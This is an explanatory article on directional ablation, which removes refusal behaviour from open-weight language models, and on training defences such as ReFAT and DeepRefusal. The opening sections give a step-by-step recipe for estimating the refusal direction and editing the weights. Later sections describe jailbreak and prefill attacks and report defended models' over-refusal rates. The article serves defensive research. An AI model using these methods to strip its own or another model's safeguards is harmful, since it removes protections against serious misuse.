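# Training language models to keep refusing after directional ablation

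## How removing one direction stops a model from refusing

Companies that release chat models train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. Directional ablation undoes that training by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations. This eliminates most of the model's tendency to refuse but leaves nearly all its other abilities intact. The removal is commonly called abliteration when it is made permanent by editing the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique, and free software now automates it. Several research groups have since tried to build models that keep refusing after the edit.

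### What the edit acts on

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each one, usually several thousand numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3). Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, a term that work on refusal takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers only add, whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. At the last token of the prompt, the stream holds the information the model uses to pick the first word of its reply.

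A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good replies, or on pairs of replies with a label for the better one. Some of the instructions are harmful, and for those the good reply is a refusal. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the opening of a refusal is the most likely continuation of a harmful request. These openings vary little. Arditi and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models tend to begin with "I cannot" and Alibaba's Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This training specifies which words the model should produce but not how the network should compute them, and the computation that emerges depends heavily on one simple internal signal.

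### Estimating the direction

To find that signal, the attacker runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The vector r is called the difference in means. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt, such as its topic or length, and leaves what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. For example, suppose the stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, with a harmful average of (4, 5) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then r = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

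The procedure needs little data. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They computed one candidate direction for every layer and for every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then tested each candidate on another 32 prompts of each kind. They chose the candidate whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it left the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a removal might block refusals merely by stopping the model from producing the word "I". For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the chosen direction came from layer 12. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

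### Removing it

Given r̂ and any residual stream vector h, directional ablation computes

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

The term r̂ᵀh is a single number, the amount of h that lies along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of h that points in the refusal direction, and the subtraction removes this part. For example, in two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component of h along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part to subtract is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The component of h′ in the refusal direction is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

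The subtraction leaves the part of h at right angles to r̂ unchanged. In a real model, it removes one dimension out of thousands, which helps explain why the model's other abilities mostly survive. Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and every token position, because a later layer could otherwise restore the component along r̂.

An attacker can get the same result without touching the model while it runs. Certain matrices write to the residual stream: the ones that embed the input tokens, and the output matrices of each layer's two components (the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP block, which processes each token separately). The attacker replaces each such matrix W with

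W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, and does the same to any constant terms the model adds. The equivalence takes only a few steps. Suppose a component receives an input t and adds Wt to the stream, so that h becomes h + Wt. Ablating the sum gives (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)h + (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)Wt. If every earlier write has already lost its component along r̂, then r̂ᵀh = 0 and the first term is simply h. The result is h + W′t, which is what the edited matrix produces by itself. Since the token embeddings at the bottom of the stack get the same edit, the condition holds at the first layer and therefore at every layer after it. The edited model is the same size as the original, runs at the same speed, and can be copied like any other file.

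A variant of the formula matters for some of the defences. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, point out that harmless prompts can have a nonzero component along r̂, so zeroing it can give the stream values it does not normally take. They subtract the component and add back the average component for harmless prompts. In the example above, the harmless average (1, 1) has a component of 1.4 along r̂, so their version returns (1.64, 0.52) instead of (0.8, −0.6). In their early small-scale trials, plain zeroing noticeably degraded the model. Arditi and colleagues saw little such damage, so the choice may matter more for some models and set-ups than for others.

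### What the original experiments found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Their main test was JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from malware to disinformation. Their refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a dozen stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This score is wrong when a model uses one of these phrases to refuse and then helps anyway, so they also had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was safe.

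Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 instructions. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers in both small and large models. When the researchers instead added r to the stream while a model processed harmless instructions, it began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The two results together make a stronger case than either would alone. Removing the direction might stop refusal only because the model needs it to function, but that would not explain why adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

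They also tested the permanent weight edit on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack, according to the benchmark's own classifier.

| Model | ASR with no attack | ASR after the weight edit, default system prompt | ASR after the weight edit, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
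| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. Llama-2's tells the model at length to be safe, and it seems to give the Llama-2 models real protection. But anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete it, so the last column is the one that applies to an attacker with the weights.

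The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 went from 79.9% to 79.8%. But Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, and every model lost between 1 and 6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose questions come close to the topics models refuse. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of the attack on a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but it requires examples of harmful answers, while this edit requires only the harmful questions.

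They describe the work as an existence proof and concede that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *INSEP*, a J.P. Morgan study comparing seven defences, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of edit to an undefended Qwen2.5-7B. Its replies to harmful requests then averaged 0.801 on a scale where 1 means full compliance.

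### Why the defence has to be in the weights

A company that hosts its own model has other protections. It can screen what users type and what the model returns, watch for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. These protections don't carry over to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but that users can trivially disable them. A filter is a separate program, and the model runs without it. The developer also can't monitor conversations, because they take place on other people's computers.

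The developer also cannot undo a mistake after releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

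They add that most misusers need no technical skill, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. This already happens on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety guardrails on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies. The count covers every method of removal, not only ablation, and an AI classifier sorted the repositories, so the count indicates little beyond the scale of this activity.

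In the threat model that Brugere and colleagues set out, the defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. The attacker has the weights and unlimited computing time offline. The attacker chooses the prompts used to estimate the direction, the layer, the strength of the removal and the number of directions to remove, and can try many combinations and keep the one that works best. Brugere and colleagues leave out fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. This is a large omission, because an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A defence against ablation blocks the attack that takes the least effort, but it doesn't prevent fine-tuning.

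Judging such a defence takes more measures than judging the attack. Many studies report the attack success rate (ASR). Others report a harm score, for which a classifier rates how far each reply complies with a harmful request, from 0 to 1, and the ratings are averaged over many requests. A broken model can also score low on both measures, so Brugere and colleagues also report coherence, the share of replies that are well-formed text without loops or gibberish, and directness, the share that answer the question asked. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. MMLU scores show whether the defence has reduced the model's general knowledge.

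### Where a defence can act

Ablation works when the attacker estimates the refusal direction correctly, refusal depends on that direction alone, and the model has no other way to refuse once that direction is removed. A defender can try to break any one of these conditions.

One option is to train the model to refuse even when the direction is removed. Yu and colleagues do this by ablating the direction during training, so that the model learns to recognise harmful requests by other signs.

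Another approach is to train the model to use more directions for refusal, so that removing one leaves the rest in place. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later findings that ordinary models may already have more than one. A related idea is to rewrite the refusals in the training data so that they spread refusal over many token positions instead of concentrating it in the first few words.

The remaining option is to make the attacker's estimate of the direction less accurate. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, argues that earlier defences overlooked how easily an attacker can extract the direction, and edits the weights to disguise the signal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also edits the weights after training, and plants a false signal for the attacker to find and remove. Brugere and colleagues instead train the model until harmful and harmless prompts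 overlap along the estimated direction, so that the difference in means captures little of what the model uses to refuse.

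## Training refusal while the direction is removed: ReFAT

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. Yu and colleagues posted the method in September 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2025. They mainly wanted to defend against jailbreak prompts, which disguise or pad a harmful request so that the model answers it. They argue that these prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction, so ablating the direction during training can simulate them with little compute. A model that learns to refuse under this simulation should also resist an attacker who ablates the direction directly.

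### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training means training a model on examples that an attack has altered to make it fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for the correct output, and E for the average over the training examples. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The attacker picks δ, a change to the input, from a set S of allowed changes. The inner problem is to find the change that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this change does little damage. The choice of S matters because the model only learns to withstand attacks in S. For example,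 an image classifier trained against small changes in pixel brightness may still fail on a rotated picture.

Yu and colleagues restate the problem for refusal. Let H be the residual stream activations for a harmful request, y_r a refusal and y_c a compliant answer. Their safety score is the log likelihood ratio of the two replies:

z(H) = log P(y_r | H) − log P(y_c | H)

If the refusal is 100 times as likely as the compliant answer, z is log 100, or about 4.6. If the two are equally likely, z is 0. (As printed, their formula divides one logarithm by the other, which would give safer models lower scores, but their prose describes the ratio above.) The attacker now adds δ to the activations instead of the input, and tries to make z as low as possible. Training tries to raise the lowest value the attacker can reach:

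max over θ of E[ min over δ in T of z(H + δ) ]

T is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all vectors up to a certain length.

Solving the inner problem takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which runs the model on a batch of examples, and one backward pass, which works out how the loss depends on each weight. Adversarial training adds a search for δ at every step. One earlier defence, R2D2, trains on jailbreak prompts that it finds with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps swapping tokens until the model complies. Yu and colleagues count 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes per training step for R2D2. Most of these passes test candidate strings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives the search as 5 × (B + 1) forward passes, where B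 is the number of candidates in a round. With 512 candidates, the search takes 2,565 forward passes, and the training pass brings the total to 2,566.

Searching over activations takes less compute, because they are continuous and gradients show which way to move them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this approach for latent adversarial training (LAT) in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They use gradient descent to find vectors of limited length that make a harmful answer likely when added to the residual stream at four layers, then train the model to refuse despite them. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per step for both LAT and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of the input tokens. These counts exaggerate the practical difference from R2D2, because a GPU can test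 many of R2D2's candidates in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

### Why ablation might replace the search

If jailbreak prompts all do roughly the same thing to the activations, a defender can apply that change directly and skip the search. Yu and colleagues tested this on the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They ran four attacks on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench: GCG; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people. For the prompts that succeeded, they measured how far each attack had moved the activations at the last token:

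shift = mean(attacked requests) − mean(original requests)

They then compared this shift with the negative of the refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. As a chance baseline, they split the pooled harmful and harmless prompts at random and used the difference between the two halves. All four attacks shifted the activations against the refusal direction far more than this baseline did, at all but the earliest layers. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later found the same pattern with six attacks, which weakened activation along the direction by up to 83%.

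To test whether this shift makes the jailbreaks work or is only a side effect, Yu and colleagues reran the successful jailbreak prompts but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the original, undisguised requests. All four attacks then largely stopped working. The models' MMLU scores changed by less than 1 point, so the intervention had not simply damaged their general abilities.

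The experiment shows that these jailbreak attacks fail while the refusal direction is strongly active, but it doesn't show whether they do anything besides suppress that direction. Arditi and colleagues had already found that adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so resetting the component to a high value might cause a refusal no matter how the jailbreak prompt had worked.

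The third piece of evidence concerns the inner problem. For each request that a model refused, Yu and colleagues added 100 vectors of length 1 to the residual stream, one at a time, and computed the safety score for each. Of these vectors, 99 were random and one was along the refusal direction. When the results were ranked, refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging perturbation.

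A small perturbation δ changes z by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient of z. Among perturbations of a given length, the one that lowers z most points opposite to g. If refusal depends mainly on the component along r̂, then g points along r̂, and the worst perturbation points along −r̂.

The same geometry shows that random vectors are a weak baseline. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64, or 0.016, along any given direction. The largest component among 99 random vectors would usually be only about 0.04. A perturbation could therefore rank above all 99 and still be far from the worst case. Yu and colleagues did not include a perturbation found by gradient search in the ranking, which would have been a much harder test. Their result supports the claim that ablation is a damaging perturbation that takes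 almost no compute to find, but it does not show that ablation approximates the worst one.

### The training procedure

The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The last group teaches the model not to refuse on the strength of alarming words. Training then repeats four operations:

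1. Every 4 steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and compute the difference in means at each layer.
2. With probability p, remove each layer's direction from the activations of the harmful prompts in the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the refusals to harmful prompts and on the helpful answers to harmless prompts, whose activations stay intact.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

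In symbols, with R for the set of layerwise directions, the loss is

L = L_r + L_u

L_r = −p E[log P(y | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) E[log P(y | x, H)]

L_u = −E[log P(y | x, H)]

In L_r, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. Its two terms cover the cases with and without ablation. In L_u, x is a harmless request and y is a helpful answer. When p = 0, this is ordinary refusal training.

Suppose a model produces the desired refusal with probability 0.9 normally and 0.1 when the direction is missing. Ordinary refusal training gives a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11, which leaves little to learn. With p = 0.5, L_r is 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 1.20. Nearly all of this comes from the ablated case, so the updates mostly train the model to refuse without the direction.

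Yu and colleagues tried values of p from 0.25 to 1 and chose 0.5, which best balanced safety on plain harmful requests with safety on disguised ones. Users will run the finished model with its activations intact, so it also needs training in that condition. Training was most stable when the last 75% or the last 50% of the layers were ablated, and the final settings leave roughly the first quarter unablated. Training updates only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the frozen model. It makes a single pass through the data because further passes raised the average attack success rate.

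They also simplified the ablation for training by leaving out the step that adds back the average component for harmless prompts, because that step slowed training and improved little. In the formula and pseudocode, the removal is a subtraction, H − R, but the text describes a projection. The two operations give different activations, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between them. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

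### Why the direction must be recomputed

Each update changes the weights, which changes the activations and the refusal direction. Suppose training kept ablating the original direction, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) in the two-dimensional example from the previous section. The model could reduce its loss by moving the same harm signal to (−0.8, 0.6). This vector is at right angles to r̂, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so ablating r̂ would not affect the signal. The model would refuse throughout training, but an attacker who estimated the direction again on the finished model would find (−0.8, 0.6) and remove it. Recomputing the direction every few steps prevents this, because the next estimate matches the signal's new direction.

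ReFAT re-estimates the direction frequently, but each estimate is rough. It takes the raw difference in means from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and doesn't check that removing the direction stops refusals. Arditi and colleagues did check this, with a larger sample. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tried updating the direction during training for their own defence, DeepRefusal, but the estimates were so unstable that they computed it once beforehand instead. ART, from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), recomputes the direction and searches for the layer where ablation does the most harm.

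Recomputing the refusal direction adds little computation. Yu and colleagues report an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step. If a batch holds 32 examples, the 64 prompts for each new estimate take two extra forward passes every four steps, which explains the extra half pass. They say R2D2 takes 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio fits forward passes alone. With forward and backward passes combined, R2D2 takes 2,572 and ReFAT takes 2.5, so R2D2 takes about 1,030 times as many. LAT and CAT each take about 9 times as many as ReFAT.

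### Results under ablation and under jailbreak prompts

The test set contained 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench. Three classifiers judged each reply, and the attack success rates below are averages of their verdicts. MT-Bench rates conversation quality on a scale up to 10. The XSTest column gives the share of 100 held-out harmless prompts that the model answered, so a lower number means more over-refusal.

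| Model | Training | ASR, no attack | ASR, ablation | ASR, GCG | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 10.4% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 65.9 | 7.24 | 97.2% |
| | Refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 65.0 | 6.85 | 96.4% |
| | R2D2 | 4.8% | 43.9% | 22.5% | 64.4 | 6.66 | 90.2% |
| | CAT | 7.4% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 65.0 | 6.94 | 96.6% |
| | LAT | 3.3% | 45.0% | 9.1% | 63.8 | 6.54 | 98.0% |
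| | ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 65.2 | 6.98 | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 41.1% | 85.6% | 63.5% | 58.9 | 7.02 | 92.4% |
| | Refusal training | 13.5% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 58.2 | 6.70 | 88.4% |
| | R2D2 | 5.6% | 44.6% | 22.7% | 57.2 | 6.97 | 80.0% |
| | CAT | 9.7% | 67.2% | 19.9% | 57.6 | 6.85 | 83.6% |
| | ReFAT | 5.8% | 21.1% | 16.6% | 58.2 | 6.94 | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 28.7% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 52.0 | 6.60 | 89.2% |
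| | Refusal training | 5.1% | 44.2% | 54.7% | 52.4 | 6.46 | 88.4% |
| | CAT | 4.4% | 64.4% | 14.9% | 50.9 | 6.50 | 87.9% |
| | ReFAT | 5.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 52.4 | 6.53 | 88.7% |

Under ablation, ReFAT reduced the attack success rate from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma. On Llama, ablation raised the share of the defended model's replies that the classifiers judged harmful only slightly, from 7.6% to 10.4%. On Mistral and Gemma, about a fifth of the requests still got a harmful answer, several times the rate without an attack.

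The comparison with ordinary refusal training is the most informative because it used the same data and differed only in leaving out the ablation. On Llama, ordinary refusal training left the success rate at 50.8%, almost where it started. More examples of refusal therefore do little for Llama unless the direction is removed during training. On Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone halved the rate, so the ablation accounts for a smaller part of ReFAT's gain there. The LAT figure of 45.0% is a less direct comparison because Yu and colleagues used an existing model from Sheshadri and colleagues, who had trained it on different data.

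ReFAT's lead is smaller against jailbreak prompts. On Llama, LAT and CAT both resisted GCG better than ReFAT did, but ReFAT did best against PAIR, with an attack success rate of 11.5%, compared with 16.1% for CAT and 20.7% for LAT. ReFAT's training included no jailbreak prompts, so these results support the idea that ablation simulates something the prompts have in common.

ReFAT had little effect on general ability. MMLU changed by at most 0.7 points on any of the three models, and MT-Bench fell by at most 0.26. Over-refusal rose noticeably only on Mistral, where the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same share as with refusal training. The three ReFAT models refused 0, 2 and 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which called for a refusal.

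In the example replies, ablation changed the defended Llama's tone but did not make it comply. Without an attack, it refused with a stock sentence. Under ablation, both the defended and undefended models opened in a chatty, playful tone. The undefended model then answered the request, while the defended one declined and sometimes explained why the request was harmful.

### Other languages and other directions

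Yu and colleagues also examined GCG prompts that still worked against the ReFAT-trained Llama. Some led the model to reply in Italian or very colloquial English, and it then helped with requests it would otherwise have refused. The researchers link this to the harmless prompts used to estimate the refusal direction, which were standard English instructions, and suggest using a wider range of languages and styles.

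In the min-max problem, the attacker chooses from a large set of perturbations. ReFAT replaces that set with one direction per layer, which it always estimates with the same method, from the same pool of prompts and at the same token position. An attacker with the weights doesn't have to follow any of these choices.

There are reasons to expect some protection to carry over. Each estimate comes from a new random sample and a slightly different model, so training covers many neighbouring directions instead of one fixed vector. Jailbreak prompts also became less effective (on Gemma, for example, GCG's success rate fell from 61.4% to 11.6%), which suggests that the model learned more than how to cope with a single projection.

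The main reason for doubt is that ReFAT removes only the current direction. The model could return to a direction it used earlier, or keep several that must all be present for it to refuse. Coalson and Hong tested a related procedure on Llama-3-8B, with ten rounds of training that each ablated only the newest direction. The final model had several directions that could each trigger refusal, but removing all ten together raised the attack success rate from 0% to 97%. They found the directions by gradient search and trained much longer between estimates, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ReFAT, but it shows that a model can learn to refuse with each direction removed in turn and still fail when an attacker removes them all.

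The attack's success also depends on which model the attacker uses to estimate the direction. Abbas, Petrova and Lyons (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied versions of Llama-2-7B with different safety training. The LAT version resisted directions estimated on the other models better than they did, but was more vulnerable to a direction estimated on itself. Two components accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which made the refusal signal easier to isolate. ReFAT should be less exposed to this problem, because it keeps recomputing the direction on the model during training. But Yu and colleagues give only the general formula for their ablation attack and don't specify whether they re-estimated the direction on each defended model. If they reused the original model's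 direction, the low success rates would be weaker evidence that ReFAT resists an attacker who starts from the released weights.

Brugere and colleagues think this kind of robustness is tied to the estimate of the direction used in training, because harmful and harmless prompts remain separable and an attacker can always compute a new direction. Later tests were less favourable to ReFAT than the original ones. It scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models that Brugere and colleagues compared.

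## Random and simulated attacks during training: DeepRefusal and ART

ReFAT removes a separate, frequently re-estimated direction at each layer while the model processes a harmful prompt. Two later defences also train the model under ablation but apply it differently. DeepRefusal removes one fixed direction at random layers and token positions, and also trains the model to refuse after its reply has begun with harmful text. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) searches for the layer where ablation does the most damage and trains the model against that edit.

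### Refusing partway through a reply

Xie and colleagues designed DeepRefusal (Findings of EMNLP, 2025) to fix a second weakness besides the reliance on one direction. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" may be unlikely to refuse once a reply has started some other way. Anyone who runs the model can exploit this with a prefill attack, which fixes the opening words of the reply to an agreeable phrase. When Xie and colleagues began the replies to 100 harmful instructions with harmful text of increasing length, longer openings led to more harmful answers.

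Before training, DeepRefusal computes a single direction r̂ for the whole model with the search that Arditi and colleagues devised. During training, the method makes two kinds of random draw. Q_l is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and decides whether layer l is open to ablation. M_{l,t} follows the same rule for token t within that layer. The activation becomes

h′ = h − Q_l M_{l,t} r̂(r̂ᵀh)

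Ablation happens only where both draws equal 1. With p = 0.5, the value Xie and colleagues chose, it happens at a quarter of the combinations of layer and token. The pseudocode has separate draws for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

The model can restore the harm signal in these gaps, but it can't rely on writing the signal only once. In a 32-layer model, the chance that a token's residual stream is never ablated is 0.75³², or about 1 in 10,000. On average, only three layers follow the last ablation. Later layers therefore have to write the signal again, or the model has to carry it in another direction.

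The training loss is

L = −α E[log P(y | x′, y′_{<k}, H′)] − (1 − α) E[log P(y | x, H′)]

H′ is the activations after the random ablation. In the first term, x′ is a harmful request, y′_{<k} is the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and y is a refusal. The second term covers examples without a harmful opening, both harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The weight α is 0.2. If a model produces the desired reply with probability 0.9 on ordinary examples but only 0.01 after a harmful opening, the first term is 0.2 × 4.61 = 0.92 and the second is 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.08, so the updates mostly teach the model to recover from the harmful opening. As printed, the formula applies the ablation to harmless conversations too, whereas ReFAT leaves them intact.

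The training set has 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Training a LoRA adapter on it takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

### What DeepRefusal stops

Xie and colleagues tested four chat models on 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but used only 100 requests for GCG. They also ran CodeAttack, which rewrites a request as a programming task and is unlike anything in the training data. They ran ablation twice, once with the direction from the original model and once with a direction re-estimated on the defended model. The table gives attack success rates.

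| Model | Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefill | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| | Refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| | Refusal training with harmful openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| | Circuit breakers | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 48.0% | 1.2% |
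| | LAT | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 49.0% | 34.0% | 30.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 86.5% | 82.0% | 95.8% | 94.8% | not reported |
| | DeepRefusal | 73.5% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | not reported |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 89.6% | 46.0% | 17.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
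| | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Circuit breakers are an earlier defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. For Mistral, which refuses few requests to begin with, the "original" direction comes from a version with added refusal training.

On Llama-3 and Gemma, DeepRefusal stopped nearly every attack, including both forms of ablation. Xie and colleagues describe the overall result as a reduction of about 95% in attack success, but two results fall well short of that. CodeAttack still worked on 73.5% of requests to the defended Mistral. On Llama-2, ablation with the original direction never succeeded, but re-estimating the direction on the defended model raised the success rate to 36.9%. The reverse happened with circuit breakers on Llama-3, where the success rate was 48.0% with the original direction and 1.2% with the new one, so an evaluation needs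 to test both.

Xie and colleagues also tried other ways of constructing the direction on Llama-3. One uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Two others come from work that finds several distinct refusal directions in one model. None of these attacks succeeded on more than 1.3% of requests. The paper describes the attacks as differing only in how they construct the direction, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that remove several directions at once.

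DeepRefusal's results in other languages are useful because ReFAT had failed on some prompts that led the model to reply in Italian. The defended Llama-3 gave harmful answers to less than 1% of harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, compared with 20% to 29% without the defense. The defended Mistral gave harmful answers to between 3% and 6%. This test did not combine a change of language with ablation.

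DeepRefusal harmed conversational ability more than knowledge. Llama-3's MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 63.6, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 72.4 and its MT-Bench rating fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on the same data accounts for part of the MT-Bench drop, since it alone lowered the rating to 6.27. Mistral and Gemma scored slightly higher on MT-Bench with DeepRefusal than with ordinary refusal training.

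The DeepRefusal models also refused many harmless prompts. On 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they refused 29.0% (Llama-3), 21.5% (Llama-2), 8.5% (Mistral) and 30.5% (Gemma). Models given refusal training refused 39.5%, 51.0%, 33.0% and 20.0%, in the same order. Without figures for the original models, we can't tell how many of these refusals the defence added.

### How much to ablate, and which direction

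Raising p makes the model more robust but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues measured this on Llama-3:

| p | ASR, original direction | ASR, re-estimated direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

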